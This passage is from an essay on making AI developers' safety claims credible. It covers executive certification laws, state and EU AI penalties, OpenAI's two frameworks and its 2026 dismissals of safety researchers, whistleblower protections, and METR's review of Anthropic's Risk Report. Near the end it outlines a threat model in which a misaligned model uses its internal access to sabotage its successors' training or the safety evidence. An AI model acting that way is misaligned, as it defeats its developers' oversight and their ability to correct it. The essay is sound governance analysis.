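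Other researchers did find a response. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found that, on average, share prices rose more than the market would predict for companies whose officers certified. Hirtle looked only at bank holding companies, 40 in total, all of which certified. Around the certification, their shares gained between 0.85% and 1% beyond what she estimated from how each bank's shares normally moved with the market. For a bank worth $10 billion, that is up to $100 million.

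On the day of signing, the gain was statistically significant only for banks that certified at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few signatures settled most of the uncertainty about the rest. More broadly, she argues that outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans and trading positions, so they learn more from a bank's oath than from, for example, a retailer's. In the following year, analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also varied less.

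These studies concern the same order and many of the same companies, so the average effect was probably small if it existed at all. The effect on banks is more relevant to AI, because a frontier developer's safety work is at least as hard for outsiders to examine as a bank's loans. But a rise in share price doesn't show that investors were right to feel reassured.

Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found that investors responded more favourably to a certification when the chief executive who signed it owned more of the company's shares or sat on more outside boards, possibly because such a person had more to lose from a scandal. However, large shareholdings also give an executive a motive to inflate the share price.

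Evidence from companies that could choose whether to certify is more encouraging. Vermeer, in *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), found that firms that voluntarily included a certificate were less likely to inflate their earnings. This is roughly what the separating condition predicts, since a company with something to hide can avoid a voluntary certificate without attracting much attention. Once the law requires everyone to sign, signing no longer provides that information, so the certificate is useful only if it changes what executives do.

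### Weak controls and a failed prosecution

The effect of certification on executives' behavior is harder to measure. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak internal controls. Management was supposed to look for such weaknesses every year, but only about a third of the companies had reported any while the errors were occurring, and that share fell over time.

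Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to admit a weakness. This is the closest finding in this literature to race pressure, because bad news hurts a company most when it is raising money, which is also when investors most need to hear it. Frontier developers are nearly always raising money. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone. Rice and Weber studied only companies where something went wrong, so we can't learn from their sample how many others found a weakness and quietly fixed it because an executive had to sign.

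In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. They found that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence on whether the Act had caused this was weak. Compliance costs were substantial and hit small companies hardest, although they fell over time. Coates and Srinivasan couldn't say whether the Act had done more good than harm. The certificates are only one part of the Act, which also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on their independence.

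The first big test of the criminal penalties was the Alabama trial of Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and Scrushy had certified its accounts. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and prosecutors used their testimony against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him and were blaming him in return for lighter sentences. In June 2005, a jury acquitted him on every count.

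Prosecutors had unusually strong evidence against Scrushy. The fraud was huge, he had signed, and several senior insiders said he knew, but the jury wasn't convinced beyond reasonable doubt. Four years later, a state judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. The civil case had a lower standard of proof, and prison was not at stake.

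A 20-year sentence is therefore a much smaller threat than it looks. If a lying executive has a one in 50 chance of being convicted, the expected sentence is about five months. Executives may fear even that, since a company can't serve the sentence for them, but how much they fear it depends on whether anyone could prove what they knew. An AI company's chief executive would have an easier defence than Scrushy had, because experts sincerely disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, while accountants agree on what revenue is.

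### AI laws fine the company

California's SB 53 mostly avoids the problem of reading an executive's mind. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models, about how they manage that risk, or about whether they comply with their framework. (The law also protects employees who report such dangers.)

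SB 53 excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but reckless assurance isn't excused, so the state attorney general could win a case without proving that anyone knew the assurance was false.

The weakness is the small penalty, at most $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in almost $10 million a week, so a false assurance that brought a major launch forward by a few days could easily cover the fine. Larger developers would hardly notice it. A public finding that the company had lied would probably hurt it far more, so the quality of the investigation matters more than the size of the fine.

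New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has a similar design, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines under the European Union's AI Act are larger, up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code asks them to define who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company, with some people managing the risks, others monitoring that work, and a body such as a board committee overseeing it all.

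| Rule | What brings the penalty | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 906 | Certifying a report while knowing that it falls short | The executive | $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 304 | Misconduct that forces the company to correct its accounts | The chief executive and finance chief | A year's bonuses, share awards and profits on the company's shares |
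| California's SB 53 | A false safety statement, or breaking the company's own framework | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breaking similar duties | The company | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | The company | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An EU fine is large enough to influence a board, but shareholders pay it. The executive who approved the statement may already have collected a bonus for the launch, and none of the AI laws in the table has an equivalent of section 304.

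### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking a framework that it writes itself, so the easiest way to comply is to promise less.

This possibility became concrete at OpenAI in 2026. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. On May 28, OpenAI published a second framework and designated it as the one that California law requires. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first, the Preparedness Framework. It treats the February episode as raising doubt about whether OpenAI complied with the Preparedness Framework, but in September it still described the violation only as something that some people had claimed.

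The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer document written for regulators.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses |
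| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| A model reaches the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents | Covers some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
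| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" it |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on certain conditions | No provision |

The critics' best evidence is in the third row. Both documents define the highest level of cyber danger in almost the same words. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promises to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards, but it left this promise out of the legal framework. The omission soon mattered, because when OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, it was applying a promise from the Preparedness Framework, which it had not designated for SB 53.

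The complaint about outside testing is weaker. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI committed to working with third parties in the older document but wrote only that it "may" do so in the newer one. But the older commitment applies only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants outside testing and, for capability tests, only when such testing is "available and feasible", so OpenAI could meet it without ever bringing in outside testers.

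The legal framework is also broader in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework as too mild to meet its definition of severe harm. However, the legal framework sets no danger levels for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It also uses a much lower threshold for harm, close to the one in SB 53. OpenAI would have had trouble choosing a higher threshold, so in this respect the law broadened what the company promised.

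The legal framework also omits the Preparedness Framework's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. That clause lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards in response if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and if OpenAI publicly admits the change and remains more protective than the rival. Regulators should welcome the omission, since the legal framework is enforceable. But OpenAI may not need the clause there, because it decides what level of risk is "acceptable" and could take its rivals into account without mentioning them.

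OpenAI says it has two documents because the legal framework is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and include practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two also use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and only the legal one depends on how much computing power went into a model. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

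All this is reasonable, and it is also fairly close to what the critics allege. OpenAI put what the law required into the document written for regulators and kept some of its more demanding promises elsewhere. That needn't be sinister, since a company that might be held liable for every ambitious promise would be foolish to put them all in the enforceable document. The public is also better off with a second, more demanding framework than without one. But liability seems to have led OpenAI to put its promise to halt development where it has less legal force.

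The Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force. SB 53 forbids developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes in the legal framework that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". If OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, California could argue that the claim was misleading. OpenAI could answer that it had changed its practices, as it had always said it might.

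The legal framework is harder to change quietly, because OpenAI must show material changes to its board's safety committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The charge that liability narrows promises will look much stronger if the rewrite drops the halt, and mostly wrong if OpenAI moves the halt into the legal framework.

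### Who would sign for a model?

OpenAI names two companies and no people in the responsibility section of the legal framework. One of its American companies is responsible for complying with SB 53, and an Irish subsidiary for complying with the EU Code. The subsidiary's directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes", though they presumably depend on the San Francisco headquarters for information about what the models can do.

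An early version of SB 1047, a California AI bill, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August 2024, but the final bill would still have required a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and SB 53, its less strict successor, does not require such a signature.

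A national law might repeat that choice. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that would build on the states' frontier safety laws. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the laws advanced in California, New York and Illinois are moving the country towards a common baseline. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint came out in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, so the timing was useful for OpenAI. If Congress copied SB 53 as it stands, developers across the country would have to publish frameworks and tell the truth about them, but no executive would have to certify anything.

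New York already has a better model in its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. Each year, the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must sign either a certificate that the company materially complied or an acknowledgement that it didn't, with an explanation and a timetable for fixing the problems. This choice lets an executive with doubts tell the truth without breaking the law. The SEC offered a similar choice in 2002. The state's Department of Financial Services enforces the cybersecurity rules and will also house the office that oversees the RAISE Act, so its staff will know how such certificates work.

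For an AI release, a chief executive could swear to have read the internal criticism of the safety report, disclosed every test that undermined its conclusions, and given outside testers the model that customers will use. Prosecutors could check those claims against logs and emails. The certificate should avoid the word "safe", because such a judgement would be hard to prove false in court.

The most valuable part of section 302 to copy is the duty to build a system that brings bad news to the person who signs. An OpenAI executive who had sworn that such a system existed would have had good reason to make sure the early signs of the Hugging Face breach reached top executives. Building the system takes months, but a developer can do it long before a launch, so signing should add very little delay when a rival is close.

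## Employees who can contradict the company: OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

The people who run a model's safety tests usually know more about the results than the executive who vouches for them. If these employees could contradict a false attestation without losing their jobs or savings, their employer would have good reason not to issue one, and outsiders would have some reassurance when nobody objected. OpenAI has given its staff two reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that threat, but in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with outside experts.

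### When silence is evidence

Suppose there is a one in five chance that a developer's attestation is false, and that 20 employees would know if it were. If speaking up is fairly safe, each of them might have a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one speaks up is then 88%, so if nobody does, an outsider can lower their estimate of the probability that the attestation is false from 20% to about 3%. If speaking up could ruin them, each employee might have only a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one speaks up then falls to 18%, and if nobody does, the outsider can lower their estimate only to 17%.

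The developer can make the same calculation. With the first section's figures (a loss of 1,000 on exposure and a gain of 200 during a race), it still expects to gain from lying when the chance of exposure is 18%, but not when it is 88%.

A company can also weaken this check by limiting who sees the evidence, without threatening anyone. If only two people know the truth, there is a 19% chance that one of them speaks, even when speaking is fairly safe.

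The calculation overstates how well the mechanism works because it assumes that the 20 employees decide independently. In practice they attend the same meetings, hear the same reassurances and often own shares that would gain value from a successful launch. Boeing's certifiers noticed several of the problems with MCAS, but their colleagues talked them out of their concerns.

Letting employees criticize the company without losing money is usually worthwhile, because outsiders mostly need to know what to conclude when nobody has complained. Silence is better evidence that nothing is wrong when employees could have spoken freely. The one drawback is that it becomes harder to tell sincere complaints from grudges, since an employee who gives up a fortune to complain is probably sincere.

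### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests over several years. Once vested, equity normally belongs to the employee, like wages already paid. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

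Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign the agreement when he left that April. According to *The New York Times*, his equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he was prepared to lose it. This made his criticisms unusually credible. But other former employees might have stayed quiet either because they were content or because they were protecting their equity. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and because the agreement was secret, they didn't know to discount the silence.

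Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity or stop people from selling it, though Altman may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

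Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defence, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that keeps people quiet.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated.

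They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom for staff to raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

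The fourth request is the most ambitious, because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed and then publish the company's secrets. A company could reasonably refuse it and still grant the other three.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. By then, whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. The company replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit agreements.

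### Warnings that didn't change the schedule

Employees can speak freely inside a company without changing what it does. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

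If that account is right, the employees correctly identified the weakness and told the people who could fix it, but the company put the launch schedule first. Outsiders learned about the warning only after the damage was done. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, sent on August 31, didn't mention the warning.

Internal channels for raising concerns are seriously limited under race pressure, because a company can keep them open and ignore the warnings. The channels don't delay a launch by themselves, so a company in a hurry has little reason to abolish them. A warning can affect an outsider's view of an attestation only if it reaches someone who doesn't share the company's deadline.

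### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

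OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers answered on October 8 with a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's safety committee. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

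| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed, and they followed the norms of the time |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It did not link the firings to METR | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
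| Balesni's outside work | No specific public explanation | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No specific public explanation | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
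| The motive | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

The two sides disagree most about the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation had established the violations. But a policy that is clear in general can still leave a good deal unclear when a company brings in outside investigators for the first time, so both sides could be describing the same conduct fairly accurately.

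More details came out later in October. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. A careful researcher and a leaker could both have reasons to use disappearing messages, so the setting doesn't establish whether they did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that included anything useful to an attacker, OpenAI had a real security reason to control it.

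We can't tell who is right from OpenAI's general statements, because an employer could cite confidentiality and a loss of trust whether it had strong evidence of misconduct or just wanted to be rid of awkward employees. The researchers also have an interest in their version, but more of it could be checked. For example, OpenAI's records should show whether Wang asked IT to remove her access and when she reported opening the email.

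In a similar, earlier dispute, OpenAI fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had removed sensitive details from a document before sharing it with outside researchers, and that a major reason he was fired was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Most other employees can't see the evidence either, so the dismissals affect them the same way whoever is right. They know that OpenAI dismissed people whose work included talking to outside safety groups, and that a security guard walked one of them out. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The researchers aren't neutral, but some employees have very likely become more cautious. Reports that the company examined personal phones may also make employees doubt any promise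 of anonymity.

OpenAI's staff had spoken up before. The letter says that 394 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition about slowing automated AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling an outsider that a particular test went badly, which is the kind of disclosure that would expose a false attestation.

### The resignation of David Robinson

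On October 3, two days after the first report of the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr.

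Robinson argued that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's method of releasing models and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with overlapping safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. No reports have linked his resignation to the dismissals.

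Robinson's criticism is strong evidence of pressure inside the company, and it supports the account of executives who wanted testing to keep pace with the launch schedule. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's attestations were true, because a rushed process can still produce an honest report, and he isn't known to have said that any of the 12 reports contained a false statement.

Some online readers complained that AI employees raise moral objections only after they have made their money, and reasonably asked that anyone who resigns in protest disclose their shareholding. But if Robinson could criticise OpenAI without forfeiting his equity, the 2024 reform was working as its supporters hoped. It made his resignation less of a sacrifice than Kokotajlo's, and it makes the silence of other former employees slightly more informative.

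### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic has written more of these protections into its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

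Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who made it from retaliation. Every quarter, it tells the board about the reports, including those it could not substantiate. Including those matters because the managers who dismiss a complaint may be the people it embarrasses. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

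At Anthropic, at least 200 staff see the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. By the earlier arithmetic, this wide readership may be the most useful protection, because a false statement would have to get past hundreds of readers, some of whom ran the tests. Those who see the full text can also compare it with the public version and object if Anthropic has cut something important. If the report covers a model past the automated research threshold, such an omission obliges Anthropic to commission an outside review.

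Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let anyone who signs such an agreement say that it exists. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

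AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's detailed reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company followed every rule has nothing to report under it. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But that month it also removed the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which left fewer firm commitments whose breach employees could report.

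There is also little public evidence of how Anthropic's reporting channel works in practice. The company could publish the number of reports it receives each year and the share it substantiates without identifying anyone. Until it does, its arrangements look better than OpenAI's on paper, but there is no public record of them holding up in a serious dispute.

### What the law protects

A company can withdraw its own protections, so employees also need some that it can't change.

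| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
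| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US federal law) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and some security lapses | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |

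SB 53 partly answers the complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter, because it protects some warnings about dangers that are not illegal. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who thinks monitoring is too weak would have trouble showing in advance that the weakness posed a specific danger on that scale. The two people who warned OpenAI's executives might have struggled to meet this test.

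SB 53's definition of a covered employee may also exclude a contractor who discovers a falsified safety test, or an engineer on a product team. The engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only when reporting a suspected violation.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, which would be much harder than making a public statement about trust.

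California law probably wouldn't have protected the three OpenAI researchers, at least for anything they told METR or Redwood. Nolan quotes a post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, explaining that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. An employee with a serious concern that autumn could have taken it, with legal protection, to California's attorney general, who had just subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks.

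European law goes further on public disclosure. An employee can go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within three months of a report, or six in some cases, or if the employee has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it is less clear how much it would help someone whose employer and workplace are in San Francisco.

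The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader than SB 53 because it includes contractors and doesn't require a danger to meet a fixed threshold of deaths or dollar damage. An employee who won a case could get the job back with double the lost pay, and a company couldn't make staff sign the protection away. The bill would not protect someone who took a concern straight to a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

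### What happens to people who speak

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. This makes employees one of the best sources of detection, though 17% is low for people who work where the fraud is happening.

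Retaliation helps explain why more employees don't speak up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Among American workers who reported misconduct, the share who said they suffered retaliation afterward rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys. A rise that large in three years is hard to take at face value, but even a 44% rate would deter many people from reporting.

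Legal protection hasn't reliably fixed this. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also prohibits public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the Act's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of the cases the government decided at the initial stage. Some of the complaints were surely weak, but an engineer deciding whether to challenge next week's launch can't rely much on a remedy that may take years and usually fails.

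Paying whistleblowers seems to work better. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. None of the AI laws in the table offers a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of large penalties it collects, so an employee who exposed a false safety claim in Anthropic's share prospectus might qualify for a reward if the claim misled investors.

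Internal reporting has a more encouraging record. In a 2020 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines, and found that companies whose employees used the system more faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. In their summary of the research, a one standard deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevents legal trouble. It does suggest that a developer deserves little credit for having no internal complaints.

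Anthropic uses NAVEX too, according to AIWI. But most companies' hotlines handle familiar problems, such as harassment or theft, where people roughly agree on what counts as misconduct. An AI researcher, by contrast, may have to persuade managers, just as a rival is about to launch, that an ambiguous test result matters.

### False alarms and real secrets

Some complaints will be wrong. Suppose, in the earlier example, that there is a 30% chance that someone mistakenly calls a true attestation false. A complaint then raises the probability that the attestation is false from 20% to about 42%. This is a good reason to investigate, but the company would still be telling the truth more often than not. NAVEX's figures are loosely similar, since companies substantiate a little under half of the reports they investigate.

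A developer also has secrets it ought to keep. A researcher who reveals how a safeguard works may help someone get around it, and details of a company's infrastructure can help thieves steal a model. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that OpenAI had revealed too little about the dismissals, because whether such drastic action was justified depended on what kind of information was involved.

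A developer can allow for both problems by naming outsiders who may receive sensitive evidence and writing down beforehand what staff may tell them. The fired researchers asked OpenAI for such rules. An employee who followed the rules would have a defence, and an employer could show that someone had broken them.

OpenAI could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence against the three researchers and publish a short finding. Without revealing any secrets, the lawyer could state what type of information was involved and whether managers had approved the contacts. If OpenAI's case is as strong as it says, the review would do it very little harm, but it would do much more harm to a company that had fired people for being inconvenient.

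## Outside review promised in advance: METR's assessment of Anthropic's Risk Report

An AI company can't fire an outside reviewer for contradicting it, but it can choose whom to invite and what to let them read. Since October 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time, but has been much less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons. In October 2026, it found the latest Risk Report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, where a model has goals its developer didn't intend.

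### Why the order matters

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company's safety report reaches the wrong conclusion. A competent reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports and, by mistake, 30% of wrong ones. If the company names one reviewer beforehand and publishes whatever that person writes, an endorsement should lower the outsiders' estimate from 20% to about 8%.

Suppose the company quietly consults three such reviewers, who judge independently, and publishes one favourable opinion. There is a 66% chance that at least one of them would endorse a wrong report, so the same endorsement lowers the chance that the report is wrong only to 14%. Few companies would be this crude, but they can get a similar effect by inviting someone known to be sympathetic, or by commissioning a review only when the internal results look good.

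Promising a review in advance also makes it noticeable if the review never appears. If nobody expects a review, a company can withhold a harsh one without anyone asking about it.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

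The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The first condition has no such safeguard, because it depends on what Anthropic concludes about its own models. Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until November 2026, so its August report did not require outside review, but METR reviewed two sections of it anyway.

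Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to get around the first condition by requesting an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. But a review the Trust requests may be private, in which case the public might never learn the findings.

Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says that it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

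Anthropic may withhold passages from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because they are sensitive. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, explains any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. About once a year, a separate third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

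### What Anthropic claimed in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, the report is 186 pages long and raises Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

A company such as Anthropic now relies on its models for much of its own work and gives them access to sensitive systems. The worry is that a misaligned model could use that access for sabotage, for example by tampering with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. The damage might be impossible to undo by the time anyone noticed.

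The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, which come down to roughly four reasons for calm:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is unlikely. If it exists throughout a model's behaviour, it is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
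- If a model did try something catastrophic, Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm.

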